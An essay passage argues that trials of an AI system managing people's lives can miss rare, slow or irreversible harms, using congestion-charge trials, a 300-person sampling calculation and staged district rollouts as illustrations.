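Trials work well for a congestion charge because the trial charge and the permanent one are much the same. A trial of an AI system differs from a permanent system because people can leave, which affects how they feel and how the operator behaves. The photograph experiment suggests that people who are free to leave might like the system less than they would if they were stuck with it. But they also keep their homes, skills and other doctors, and the operator has every reason to treat them well. These two effects work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger.

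Small trials also miss rare harms. If a system drives one person in a thousand to despair, a trial of 300 people has about a 74% chance of including no such person, but a country of ten million would have 10,000 of them. Some losses take years to appear, such as the cognitive decline that follows early retirement. Children who grow up under the system will also never have had the preferences that the adults brought to the trial.

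Operators could extend a system one district at a time and keep some places outside it for comparison, which would catch many of the slower and rarer harms. But adding the last district would remove both the comparison and the place to go back to, and no earlier stage of the trial could have tested how that affects people.
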